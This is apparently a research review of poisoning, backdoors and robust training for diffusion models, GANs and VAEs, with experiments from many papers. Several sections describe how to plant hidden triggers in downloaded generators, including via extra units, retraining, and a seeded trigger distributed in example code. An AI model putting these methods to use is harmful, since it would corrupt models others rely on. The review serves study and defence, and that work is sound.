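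Their method splits the data into blocks, averages the relevant statistics within each block, and takes the geometric median of the block averages. An altered row can spoil only the block that contains it. If an attacker has changed 50 of 1,000 rows, Schwank and colleagues recommend 200 blocks of five. At most 50 blocks are then bad, and the remaining 150 or more keep the median near the right value. Taking the median of block averages rather than of single rows reduces the error that a median introduces when the data are skewed.

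As the dataset grows, the estimate converges to the true parameters if the altered share shrinks towards zero, even if an attacker chooses the changes. Schwank and colleagues tested the method on rainfall records from 30 weather stations around the Alps, replacing 5 per cent of the records with random values. They treated connections across the mountains as errors. These made up 13.5 per cent of the connections found by the standard method and 7.0 per cent of those found by the robust method.

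The proof applies to exponential families, models in which the data enter through a fixed list of statistics. These statistics can be averaged once, and the fitting problem has a single lowest point. In a neural diffusion model, each image's contribution changes whenever the network changes, and the loss does not have this simple shape. A developer could take medians of blocks of gradients during training, but this proof would not show that the result was safe.

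Even a version for diffusion models would need clean data to outnumber poisoned data in the part of the training set under attack. In the Caltech15 experiment at the higher poison rate, poisoned pictures outnumbered genuine ones under the binoculars caption, so the genuine pictures were the outliers and a median could favour the poison.

### When a little corruption helps

Some errors in the training data may be useful. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 models on ImageNet and on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They gave between 0 and 20 per cent of ImageNet pictures a random wrong label and swapped captions between pairs of CC3M pictures. Corruption of up to 7.5 per cent improved FID, the variety of the output and the score for how well pictures matched their captions. Most measures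 got worse again at higher levels, though some stayed better than with clean data.

The benefit remained after Chen and colleagues adapted the models to follow outlines and other spatial guides. It also appeared with a different network design, wrong labels confined to certain classes, and captions that GPT-4 had corrupted.

Their explanation is that a model trained with perfectly clean labels can stay too close to the individual training examples. Slight label errors weaken this tie, so the model covers more of the space between examples. For a simplified model whose data form Gaussian clusters, they prove that a little noise in the label's numerical code increases variety and brings the output closer to the true distribution. A practical method based on this idea adds random noise to the codes during training and leaves the labels correct. It improved several models, so a developer can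 get the benefit without keeping any false captions.

This is consistent with the results on outliers, because every picture in these datasets was genuine and only the labels were wrong. It also does not show that poisoning is harmless, because the errors were random. At 7.5 per cent corruption, each ImageNet label has roughly 100 wrong pictures drawn from 999 other classes, whereas an attacker would choose 100 pictures of the same wrong subject.

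### Poisons with small errors, rare images with large ones

Losses that discount large errors rely on bad images being hard to predict. Associative poisoning breaks this assumption, because a smiling face with glasses is an ordinary image that can have a small error and therefore keep its full weight.

Robust losses offer no obvious protection against malicious curation in self-consuming loops. The images that malicious users pick come from the model itself, so the next model will already predict them well if it starts from the same weights. A loss that gives more weight to well-predicted images would then weight them at least as heavily as real photographs.

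*Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) proposes one method for false labels and another for corrupted images. A mislabeled image is itself normal, but the network predicts it better under another label. The first method therefore compares the error under the given label with the error under the alternatives, and reduces the image's weight if an alternative fits better. The second keeps a running average of each image's error, measured mostly when there is little noise, and gives less weight to the images with the highest averages. Both improved on standard training and on earlier robust methods in tests with corrupted data.

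Comparing labels could expose a picture of a dog captioned "cat" that a simple error threshold would miss. But the comparison needs a list of alternative labels, which is easier to supply for ten classes than for free-text captions. It also works only if the network has learned the right meaning of each label, and a concentrated attack may corrupt that meaning before the comparison begins.

Kurucu and colleagues also warn that their error score may discount rare but valid images, and Dao and colleagues note a similar risk for unbalanced transport. Suppose the typical mismatch is 0.5 for a common kind of image and 4 for a rare kind. The Hellinger loss gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.37, so each rare image counts for about 42 per cent as much as a common one. The model then learns the rare kind more slowly, so its errors on that kind stay large and the weights stay low. A model could lose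 most of an unusual subject this way with little change in FID, because the subject is also rare in the reference images.

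## How are GANs and variational autoencoders poisoned?

Researchers planted backdoors in GANs and autoencoders two years before BadDiffusion. Most of these attacks require control of the training process. For GANs, this is mainly because the model's input is random noise, which someone who only supplies images cannot influence. Researchers have also developed training losses that make GANs and VAEs less sensitive to outliers.

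### Why a hidden trigger has to be in the noise

A text-to-image model trains on pairs of captions and images, so an attacker can link a word to the wrong picture by supplying false pairs. A basic GAN has no captions, and its training images aren't paired with the noise vectors that the generator takes as input. The generator is trained only to make its outputs, taken together, resemble the training images. If an attacker adds pictures of a devil's face to a set of handwritten digits, the generator is trained to produce devils too, but the data doesn't link them to any particular noise vector.

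Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, tried this plain form of data poisoning and found it inadequate. In theory, if target images make up 10 per cent of the training data, the GAN produces one from 10 per cent of random noise vectors, so someone who generates 20 images has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A lower percentage would be harder to notice. But in their experiments, the GAN reproduced the target images reasonably well only when they made up at least 10 per cent of the data, and by that point training had become unstable.

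Rawat and colleagues also prove that a backdoor whose target images are unlike anything in the normal data is perfectly hidden only if the noise vectors that trigger it have zero probability in ordinary use. A single vector meets this condition, because a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting it exactly. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so vectors very close to the trigger also produce something like the target, but the chance of drawing one can still be negligible. If noise vectors had 128 numbers and every all-positive vector set off the backdoor, a random vector would still do so only once in about 3 × 10³⁸ draws.

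These limits apply to hidden triggers. An attacker who wants to change a GAN's ordinary output doesn't need a trigger. Mohus and colleagues showed with associative poisoning that altering the training data alone can be enough.

Attackers can also put a trigger in the training data when the model's input is an image. Sun and colleagues describe an attack on models that remove rain and snow from road scenes for self-driving cars. These models train on pairs of pictures, one with bad weather and one without. The attackers pasted a red traffic light into the bad-weather picture of a pair and a green light in the same place in the clear picture. The trained model still removed the rain, but it also turned red lights green. The attackers could restrict this change to marked scenes by adding a separate mark to some pairs.

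### A second discriminator

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) linked images to noise by training one generator against two discriminators. The first works as usual, comparing the generator's output from ordinary noise with normal training images. For the second, the attacker changes the last number in each noise vector to −100 and compares the output with a different set of images. The generator's training maximises

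½ · E[log D(G(z))] + ½ · E[log D_b(G(z_b))]

where z_b is a noise vector with the trigger and D_b is the second discriminator. The numbers in a noise vector normally come from a standard Gaussian distribution, so −100 is a hundred standard deviations from the average and will not occur by chance.

In one test, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 photographs produced handwritten digits when the noise contained the trigger. The digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3 per cent worse than a clean GAN's. The model's FID on ordinary noise was 8.7, which Salem and colleagues report as 1.6 per cent worse than a clean GAN's. In another test, the trigger restricted the output to cars, birds and planes. The FID on ordinary noise was again 8.7, but they report this as 1.25 per cent better than a clean GAN's. The two comparisons imply different scores for the clean model, so differences this small are probably due to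 chance. The scores still suggest that the backdoor had little effect on normal images.

### Changing the loss or the network

Salem and colleagues' method requires the training data and a delicate balance between three networks. Rawat and colleagues looked for simpler methods that would also work on a finished model. Their main tests used a devil icon as the target and a single random vector of 100 numbers as the trigger. All three of their attacks minimise a loss of the form

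L_ordinary + λ · ‖G(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

The first term keeps the ordinary output normal, the second makes the trigger produce the target, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacks differ in how they apply it:

- TrAIL trains a new model from scratch and uses the model's usual training loss as the first term.
- ReD retrains a finished generator, using the first term to keep its output on ordinary noise close to the original's.
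- ReX leaves the finished generator's weights unchanged and trains extra units alongside them.

ReD and ReX need no training data. An attacker could download a public generator, add the backdoor and publish the result as a harmless copy.

The table shows FID on ordinary output, with the attack figures averaged over five triggers. Rawat and colleagues ran BAAAN for comparison, but not on the VAE, because its method is specific to GANs.

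| Model | Clean | BAAAN | TrAIL | ReD | ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, handwritten digits | 7.7 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| VAE, handwritten digits | 35.8 | – | 36.4 | 36.5 | 35.8 |

Every attack reproduced the devil closely, and the three new attacks had little effect on FID. BAAAN raised FID on the digits by about a quarter, a worse result than in Salem and colleagues' own tests. The two papers used different GANs, so it is unclear how much damage BAAAN usually does.

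TrAIL depended heavily on the choice of trigger. When Rawat and colleagues used a vector of zeros, the centre of the noise distribution, FID on the digits rose to 277.5 and the model was useless. ReD and ReX still worked with the same trigger.

They then attacked StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces, with a version of ReX. The trigger made the model produce a picture of a stop sign, while pixel values in faces generated without the trigger changed by just over 2 per cent on average. The attack took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41 days to train StyleGAN.

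Such a backdoor activates only when someone feeds in the right noise. Rawat and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish example code with a fixed random seed, so that anyone who ran it would draw the trigger vector. They also argue that the possibility of offensive output alone could force a company to withdraw a model. Still, a user who draws fresh noise will almost certainly never see the target, a weakness that BadDiffusion shares.

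### Could a buyer find the backdoor?

Sampling is a poor way to look for these backdoors. Rawat and colleagues generated a million images from each attacked model, and none resembled the devil.

A more direct method takes a suspected target and adjusts the noise vector step by step to bring the output as close to it as possible. This recovered the devil almost exactly from the models attacked with BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD. It failed on the GANs attacked with ReX but worked on the VAE. The search requires full access to the network and a good idea of what the target looks like, and a buyer may have neither.

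Inspecting the weights can reveal some backdoors. In the smaller models, ReX's extra units leave blocks of zeros in the weights, which are easy to spot. The altered StyleGAN had no such pattern, so searching for a known target seemed to be the only way to detect its backdoor. Rawat and colleagues also switched off half the units in one layer of the digit GANs. This spoiled the target for TrAIL, ReD and ReX with little effect on ordinary images, but BAAAN still produced its target.

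A backdoor can also have more than one target image. Rawat and colleagues used ReD and ReX to make a digit generator produce a range of clothing pictures from a special set of noise vectors. A buyer looking for one particular picture might miss such a backdoor, although ReX could still be detected from the blocks of zeros in the weights.

### Poisoned autoencoders

An autoencoder's input is an image, so the trigger can be a visible mark. In their second attack, Salem and colleagues pasted a coloured square into a corner of the images in some training batches. For those batches, they changed the loss to compare the decoder's output with a target instead of the original image. The encoder therefore had to map marked images to codes that the decoder would turn into the target.

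In one version, the target was the negative of the input, with light and dark reversed, so the code had to preserve the picture's content and record whether the square was there. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the mean squared error was 0.0036 for marked images, measured against their negatives, and 0.0031 for unmarked images, only about 0.0004 more than a clean autoencoder's.

Sun and colleagues' survey presents this as an attack on VAEs, but Salem and colleagues describe plain autoencoders, which are trained without a KL term to keep the codes close to a simple distribution. The autoencoders in the experiment reconstructed existing pictures, whereas a VAE can make new ones by running only the decoder on a random code. In that case, there is no input image to which a square could be added.

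There is little evidence on poisoned VAEs as generators. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no one had studied what happens when an attacker only injects malicious examples into a generative model's training data. Rawat and colleagues' brief trial on GANs dates from the same year. Their VAE test shows that a decoder can hold a backdoor, but the attacker altered the training loss or the finished decoder, and the model was small and produced only digits. The test gives no estimate of how many planted images would corrupt a VAE.

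The KL term in a VAE's training objective keeps the codes of all training images, including planted ones, near the distribution from which the VAE later draws random codes to generate images. Some random codes should therefore decode into planted images, much as a GAN trained on devils sometimes produces a devil. Where the codes of planted and genuine images overlap, the decoder would probably output a blurred average of the two. Experiments would have to confirm both effects and measure how they depend on the share of bad data.

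### Perturbed inputs at the time of use

Much of the work on attacking VAEs targets models that have already been trained. The attacker slightly changes an input image so that the encoder produces a misleading code and the decoder reconstructs something else. This doesn't change the model's weights, so other users' images are unaffected.

According to Sun and colleagues' survey, researchers first searched for pixel changes that made the reconstruction resemble a target picture, but the results were blurry. Matching the code of the altered image to the code of the target worked better, but still required larger changes than those needed to fool an image classifier. Later studies reached different conclusions about which method works best, and one found it almost impossible to get a close match to the target with changes too small to see.

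The difficulty may arise partly because a VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, and the program draws the code from it at random. An attack can move the centre of that distribution to the right place and still fail because the draw lands somewhere else. Sun and colleagues describe a later attack that also reduced the spread of the distribution, which let it succeed with smaller changes to the image.

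An attack on one model's input can poison another model's training. Nightshade does this by misleading Stable Diffusion's image encoder, which comes from a VAE.

### Does VagueGAN's poison reach Stable Diffusion?

Poisoning might spread from a GAN to a diffusion model if the GAN's poisoned output ended up in the diffusion model's training data. Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, claim to show that poisoning transfers from a GAN to Stable Diffusion, but their experiment doesn't test transfer through training.

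The attack adds a third network, PoisonerNet, to a GAN. In 30 per cent of training steps, PoisonerNet changes the pixel values of the real image by at most about 10 out of 255. The generator takes an image as well as random noise, so its output can depend directly on that image.

To test for transfer, Faisal and Jhuma extracted the edges from the poisoned GAN's output. They gave the resulting line drawing and a text prompt to ControlNet, an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow a given outline. Both models were already trained, and the experiment didn't train them further. An altered outline can change the picture drawn from it, but it doesn't change Stable Diffusion itself, so later users would be unaffected.

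Even the difference between the clean and poisoned pictures is hard to interpret, because Faisal and Jhuma used the Canny edge detector for the clean images and the Laplacian for the poisoned ones. The two detectors produce different line drawings from the same picture, which could explain the differences in the final images, including the finer detail they saw in the poisoned ones. They give no measurement of how much of the poison survived.

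The evidence for a backdoor in the GAN itself is also weak. Faisal and Jhuma pasted a small square into the generator's input and measured how much the output changed in the same place. The average change was 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1. The output of any generator that partly copies its input might change similarly, and they don't report the change for a clean generator. Their description of the training also mentions only PoisonerNet's faint patterns, not the square.

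They also report that a standard detector missed most of the poisoned images. It flagged the most unusual 10 per cent of images, which included 10.5 per cent of the poisoned ones. About 30 per cent of all the images were poisoned, as were 30 per cent of those flagged, so the detector's results were almost the same as flagging 10 per cent at random. The poison may have been well hidden, or it may have had too little effect to detect.

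A proper test would be to train one diffusion model on images from a poisoned GAN and another on images from a clean GAN, with everything else the same, and then check whether the first model had learned the attacker's pattern. Aiken and colleagues did something similar with a backdoored diffusion model and an image classifier, so the experiment is feasible.

### Letting a GAN leave outliers out

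Defenders can also change the training objective. In *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020) applied unbalanced optimal transport to an ordinary GAN, three years before Dao and colleagues applied it to a diffusion GAN.

A Wasserstein GAN's discriminator gives each image a score D(x) instead of a probability. Training uses these scores to estimate the optimal-transport distance between generated and training images, and adjusts the generator to reduce it. Every training image must receive its full share of probability, so a few outliers far from the other images can increase the distance a great deal. The generator then has to produce some outliers to reduce it.

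The existing unbalanced version needed two linked discriminators, and Balaji and colleagues could not get it to train stably. They therefore kept one discriminator and added a network that gives each training image a weight W(x). The discriminator is trained to maximise

E[W(x) · D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

while the generator and the weights are trained to minimise it. Images that are far from anything the generator produces tend to lose weight. The weights must average 1, and a limit ρ prevents them from varying too much:

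E[(W(x) − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ

The right value of ρ depends on how much of the data is bad. To ignore a share γ of the images completely, the network has to give them a weight of 0 and each of the others a weight of 1/(1 − γ). The left-hand side then equals γ/(1 − γ), so ρ has to be at least γ/(2(1 − γ)). Balaji and colleagues recommend this minimum when γ is known. With ρ = 0.1, the network could ignore up to one sixth of the training set.

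In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits, FID against clean photographs was 37.5 without the robust weights and 29.9 with them (ρ = 0.1). When trained on a collection of sketches that already contained some other kinds of picture, the standard GAN produced some of those other kinds too, while the robust GAN produced only sketches.

On clean data, the weights changed FID by no more than about one point, even with ρ = 0.3. Balaji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model didn't lose any part of the data. But the weights, like the robust diffusion losses, could still make the model lose a rare subject, and FID might not detect it.

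Deliberate poison is a harder problem. Balaji and colleagues prove that their distance is robust to outliers, which they define as data much further from the generator's distribution than the clean data are. Images altered by associative poisoning don't meet that definition because they resemble ordinary ones. Later work has extended the approach. For example, *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (2026) applies it to conditional generation, where the user specifies something about the output.

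### A robust reconstruction loss for VAEs

The likelihood term in a VAE's objective has a similar weakness, because an image that the decoder reconstructs badly can strongly influence training. *Robust Variational Autoencoder* (Akrami and colleagues, 2019) replaces the KL divergence behind this term with the β-divergence, a measure from robust statistics. This KL divergence is separate from the objective's KL term for the codes.

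The β-divergence multiplies each example's usual training signal by the probability density that the model gives the example, raised to the power β. For a decoder that treats pixel errors as Gaussian with variance 1, this weight is proportional to

exp(−β · ‖x − x̂‖² / 2)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. When β is 0, every image has the same weight, as in ordinary training. With a larger β, badly reconstructed images count for less. The weight has the same exponential form as the one in Li and Dong's Hellinger loss for diffusion models.

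Akrami and colleagues illustrate the idea by fitting one bell curve to data that come from two, a large one for normal examples and a small one for outliers. As a made-up numerical example, suppose 90 per cent of the data come from a curve centred on 0 and 10 per cent from a curve centred on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the fitted curve has the same standard deviation, maximum likelihood centres it at 0.5, the average of all the data, while the β-divergence with β = 0.5 centres it at about 0.01.

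β is harder to choose for images because the squared error adds up over all the pixels, which also makes it harder to choose the scale of the mismatch in Li and Dong's method.

*Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with Beta Divergence* (2020) adapts the method to tables of categories and numbers, and reports better accuracy than a standard VAE on records of network traffic. The result is useful for anomaly detection, but the paper doesn't measure how well a VAE generates images after someone poisons its training set. The loss, like those for diffusion models, would give little protection against planted images with small errors.

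## Which model family holds up best when given the same bad data?

Studies that attack a single model family can't show which family holds up best, because they use different poisons, datasets and measures of damage. Comparisons between similar studies can mislead too. For example, Balaji and colleagues trained a GAN, and Dao and colleagues a diffusion GAN, on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits. The diffusion GAN had a far better FID, but it probably would have on clean photographs too.

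The few experiments that have given different kinds of model the same bad data don't support a general ranking, and as of October 2026 none seems to include a VAE. In the most direct comparison, a diffusion model learned a planted association less strongly than a GAN did, but it also learned a genuine association in its training data less strongly.

### The same false association in two models

That experiment is Mohus and colleagues' test of associative poisoning, which plants a false link between two features. Using CelebA portraits, they tried to link high cheekbones with being male, and a slightly open mouth with wearing lipstick. They swapped training images for unedited ones that had the combination they wanted, taken from a held-out fifth of the dataset.

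The table shows the largest possible attack on the first pair, in images per hundred. The figures before the arrows come from the paper, and those after them follow by arithmetic.

| | Not male | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high cheekbones | 26 → 55 | 29 → 0 | 55 |
| High cheekbones | 32 → 3 | 13 → 42 | 45 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Let a be the share of images with neither feature, d the share with both, and b and c the shares with only one. The correlation is then

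(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The attack adds ε to a and d and subtracts it from b and c. This leaves the totals under the square root unchanged and raises the numerator by exactly ε. With ε at 0.29, the correlation rises from about −0.24 to 0.94. Mutual information, which measures how much one feature reveals about the other, rises from 0.03 to about 0.57.

An attack this large replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58 per cent, which is far more than most outsiders could replace. It also needs many duplicates. If the held-out images have the same mix of features, they include about 5,300 images of men with high cheekbones. The attack inserts 35,085 such images, so each would have to appear nearly seven times on average.

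The GAN was Diffusion-StyleGAN, which adds varying amounts of noise to real and generated images before the discriminator compares them. The diffusion model was DDPM-IP, a DDPM trained with slightly perturbed noisy inputs to make it more robust to its own errors. Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting, with different random seeds, and used classifiers to detect the features in the generated images. The next table gives the averages.

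| Feature pair | Model | Correlation, clean → poisoned | Mutual information, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 → 0.483 | 0.008 → 0.119 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 → 0.201 | 0.000 → 0.022 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 → 0.440 | 0.009 → 0.093 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 → 0.161 | 0.002 → 0.012 |

Every change in the table is statistically significant. The correlation changed about half as much in the diffusion model as in the GAN for the first pair, and about 40 per cent as much for the second. The gap in mutual information looks wider mainly because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the correlation when associations are weak.

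The clean models suggest that the diffusion model shifted less because it was worse at learning correlations, whether genuine or planted. The genuine correlation between high cheekbones and being male is −0.25 in the training data. The clean GAN reproduced 54 per cent of it and the clean diffusion model only 25 per cent. If the poisoned models were trained on the version of the attack in the first table, the GAN reproduced about 47 per cent of the planted correlation and the diffusion model about 17 per cent. A better-trained diffusion model might have copied both correlations more closely. The two models saw similar numbers of training images (12 million for the GAN and 16 million for the diffusion model, counting repeats), but that doesn't mean they learned equally well. Classifier mistakes also shrink the measured correlations, possibly by different amounts for the two models.

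The diffusion model also held up better on FID. Poisoning significantly raised the GAN's FID for both pairs of features but did not significantly change the diffusion model's. Mohus and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned scores as nearly identical, so the increases were small. They computed each score against the model's own training set, which favours a poisoned model.

In a second test, the diffusion model looked more vulnerable. Mohus and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in the portraits. Only one of the six attacks changed the GAN's correlation significantly. They tried three of the six on the diffusion model, and all three did so. One of those three was meant to strengthen the correlation between green and blue, but it weakened the correlation and made the pictures greener and bluer on average.

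The choice of features may matter more than the choice of model. Mohus and colleagues also attacked Recipe1M, a collection of recipes with food photographs, but only with the GAN because the diffusion model's training was unstable. The correlation between vanilla extract and baking soda rose from 0 to 0.275, but the correlation between olive oil and eggs barely moved, from −0.143 to −0.117. Across these two pairs and the two pairs of facial features, the GAN's shifts ranged from 0.03 to 0.58. That spread is wider than the gap between the two models on either facial pair.

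They also varied the attacker's share of the data, again only for the GAN. The false association between open mouths and lipstick was significant at 10 per cent but not at 5 per cent. No one has measured the equivalent threshold for the diffusion model.

Even if one model clearly performed best, that would be weak evidence about model families in general. Diffusion-StyleGAN, for example, is a GAN trained with the kind of noise used in diffusion training, so an ordinary GAN might behave differently.

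### Missing pixels

Another comparison between a GAN and a diffusion model uses images with missing pixels. In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) deleted each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images with a fixed probability and trained on the rest. An ordinary diffusion loss can measure errors only at the surviving pixels, so the network isn't penalized for what it generates in the gaps.

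Their correction deletes a further tenth of the surviving pixels at random. The network sees the reduced image but has to predict every pixel that survived the original damage:

½ · E‖A(h(Ãxₜ, Ã, t) − x₀)‖²

Here A keeps the pixels that survived the original damage, Ã keeps those that also survived the extra deletion, and h is the network. If the original damage removed 80 per cent of the pixels, the network receives 18 per cent of the image and the loss covers 20 per cent. Only about one in 41 of the pixels missing from the network's input counts towards the loss, but the input doesn't show which, so the network has to fill them all in sensibly.

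Daras and colleagues compared this method with an uncorrected diffusion model and with AmbientGAN (Bora, Price and Dimakis, 2018). AmbientGAN damages the generated images in the same way that the training images were damaged, then has the discriminator compare the two. The generator therefore has to make complete images whose damaged versions resemble the training images.

The uncorrected diffusion model did well when few pixels were missing but performed very poorly when many were. The corrected one beat both alternatives at every level of damage. Its image quality still fell considerably, with FID rising from 1.85 on complete images to 11.7 with 20 per cent of pixels missing and 46.3 with 80 per cent.

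This is weak evidence that diffusion models cope better than GANs, because the comparison also reflects four years of general progress between AmbientGAN, from 2018, and the 2022 design on which the diffusion model builds. *Reproducing AmbientGAN* (2018) found a similar pattern within GANs. As more pixels went missing, the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, fell quickly for the uncorrected GAN and more slowly for AmbientGAN. Accounting for the damage during training seems to have helped in both families.

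Results also differ between diffusion models that correct for corrupted data. With 60 per cent of pixels missing, the method in *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Training Clean Diffusion Models from Corrupted Observations* (2024) reached an FID of 21.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.9 for Ambient Diffusion. At 80 per cent the gap was only about one point, which the paper attributes to its method's simpler network. A comparison between families would have to separate the effect of the family from such differences in design.

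Neither correction would stop an attacker who alters images without revealing which pixels changed. The damage was random, and Ambient Diffusion works only if the locations of the missing pixels are known.

A later method, *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), doesn't need such a map. It uses degraded images only at noise levels high enough to hide the damage, and clean ones at every level. Training on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave an FID of 8.79. Adding the other nine tenths as JPEG-compressed images lowered it to between 4.72 and 6.67, depending on the compression. This could be an advantage of diffusion models over ordinary GANs and VAEs, which don't train at separate noise levels. But heavy noise hides blur and compression much better than it hides a false caption. The method's successor, *Ambient Dataloops* (2026), uses the trained model to clean up the dataset and then trains again,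 which lowered FID by up to another 17 per cent. The paper compares it only with other ways of training diffusion models.

### Wrong labels

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained three kinds of model on data with the same proportions of random errors: diffusion models that generate images from a class label, image classifiers, and the language model GPT-2. They concluded that the diffusion models degraded catastrophically, the classifiers fell in between, and GPT-2 was remarkably resilient.

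They scored the diffusion models by how often a classifier recognised the requested class in the output. The table compares their results with the score a model would get by copying its mislabelled training set exactly. That second score is calculated from their clean results, which were 94.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 65.2 per cent on CIFAR-100.

| Wrong labels in training | CIFAR-10, result | CIFAR-10, exact copy | CIFAR-100, result | CIFAR-100, exact copy |
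|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| 23% | 69.9% | 72.5% | 38.9% | 50.3% |
| 33% | 57.9% | 62.9% | 30.4% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 47.4% | 17.0% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in the diffusion model's score comes from learning the false labels accurately. If half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a model that matches its training data will produce something else half the time when asked for a cat. A GAN or VAE that learned the same labels equally well would get a similar score. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion model scored much worse than an exact copy of the mislabelled data would, so the false labels did additional damage there.

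Classifiers have an easier task because they only have to choose the most likely class. With ten classes and half the labels wrong at random, the right label is still nine times as common as any one wrong label, so the CIFAR-10 classifier kept an accuracy of 85.4 per cent. When Peng and Jin instead gave every mislabelled image the label of the next class in the list, accuracy fell to 40.7 per cent, almost the same as the diffusion model's score under random errors. They didn't test the diffusion model with these consistent errors, which are closer to what an attacker would plant.

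The training also differed. GPT-2 failed to converge with its usual settings at the highest error rate, so Peng and Jin made its batches twelve times as large. They did not report a similar change for the diffusion models. Larger batches average out random errors, which may explain some of GPT-2's resilience.

### FID's bias against diffusion models

In the same experiment, the diffusion models' FID stayed fairly stable even as the share of CIFAR-10 images showing the wrong class rose above half, so FID largely missed these errors within one model family. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) found that FID is also biased between families.

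One study generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, including diffusion models, GANs, VAEs and normalizing flows. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images were real or generated, and a higher error rate meant a more realistic model. On CIFAR-10, diffusion models came first, followed by GANs, VAEs and flows. Diffusion models also led on ImageNet and on photographs of bedrooms. On portraits they tied with GANs, and VAEs came last.

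FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models that people found more realistic. Stein and colleagues traced this disagreement largely to FID's reliance on Inception. On portraits, for example, Inception's features often responded to parts of the picture outside the face. When they replaced Inception with DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a much larger and more varied set of images, the scores agreed far better with human judgement. They also found that the disagreement was not explained by diffusion models sacrificing variety for realism.

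All 41 models were trained on clean data, so this order ranks realism and doesn't measure robustness. It still matters for interpreting tests with bad data, because if a poisoned GAN has a better FID than a poisoned diffusion model, the gap may reflect bias in Inception. Comparing each poisoned model with the same model trained on clean data removes much of this bias, but only if poisoning doesn't change it.

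### What would make a comparison fair

A fair comparison would train every model on the same altered files, using an attack that can be applied to all of them. Most backdoors can't be. *BackdoorDM*, the most thorough benchmark of its kind, covers nine attacks and four defences, but only on diffusion models, and many of the attacks rewrite the diffusion loss or plant a trigger in the starting noise. A VAE or GAN would need a different version of these attacks, so any difference in the results might come from the changes to the attack rather than from the models.

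*BackdoorDM* is more useful as a guide to measurement. It gives separate scores for whether the attack hits its target, whether the rest of the image still matches the prompt, how the model behaves without the trigger, and how much time and data the attacker needs. In one test, the attacks had to make Stable Diffusion draw a cat when asked for a dog. The most successful attack, from a method called RickRolling, did so 97 per cent of the time but kept only 6 per cent of the other details in the prompt. Another, EvilEdit, succeeded only 61 per cent of the time but kept 85 per cent of the details, which makes it the more harmful of the two if the attacker wants to stay hidden.

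Results can also depend heavily on the prompts. When *BackdoorDM* tested Pan and colleagues' data-only attack with varied, detailed captions, the attack's mark appeared in 34 per cent of images. This was far less than in most of Pan and colleagues' own tests, which used the fixed caption "A photo of a" followed by the class. The attack was also easy to notice, since FID on ordinary prompts was 105.

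A fair test would also give each family more than one training loss. *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (2021) replaced 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images for an energy-based model, a type of network that gives likely images low scores. FID worsened drastically with the standard loss, but the same small network kept improving with the paper's new loss. A study that tested only one of these losses could make the whole family look fragile or robust, depending on which one it used.

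For associative poisoning, a suitable measure would be the fraction of the change in correlation between two features in the training data that appears in the model's output. Assuming the same attack size as before, this was about 49 per cent for Mohus and colleagues' GAN and 19 per cent for their diffusion model when the features were high cheekbones and being male. Researchers should also report the fraction of genuine correlations that the clean model reproduces, because a model that learns little could otherwise look robust.

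Repeated runs are essential because Li and Dong's FID scores varied by tens of points between random seeds at high levels of damage. But Mohus and colleagues needed four to eight days on one graphics processor for each model. Repeating their test with a GAN, a diffusion model and a VAE, using ten clean and ten poisoned runs of each, would take 60 runs, or 240 to 480 processor-days at that rate. That would cover only one poison and one set of small images.

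## Does theory built on likelihood apply to models trained in other ways?

A single theory of curation that covered all model families would reduce the need for expensive experiments comparing them. Ferbach and colleagues and Wei and Zhang both define each new generator as the one that maximises likelihood on the picked images, but their proofs about curation use likelihood in only one step. Any training method that reproduces its data exactly would also work in that step, so the proofs could cover GANs too if they met this condition. How well the theory applies to each kind of model therefore depends on how closely the model reproduces the images it trains on.

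### The step that uses likelihood

Let q be the distribution of the picked images and p the distribution of a candidate for the next generator. Maximising likelihood on the picks means minimising KL(q ‖ p), which is zero only when p equals q, so the best possible generator has distribution q. Both papers state this in a single sentence at the start of the proof of their update rule. They then derive how q depends on the current generator and the users' choices, without using likelihood.

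An ideal GAN reaches the same result. With the best possible discriminator, its generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which is also zero only when the two are equal. In the earlier example with very many options and 40 per cent malicious picks, an ideal GAN would settle at 70 per cent landscapes, as an ideal diffusion model would. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) defines the self-consuming loop for any algorithm that turns a dataset into a generator.

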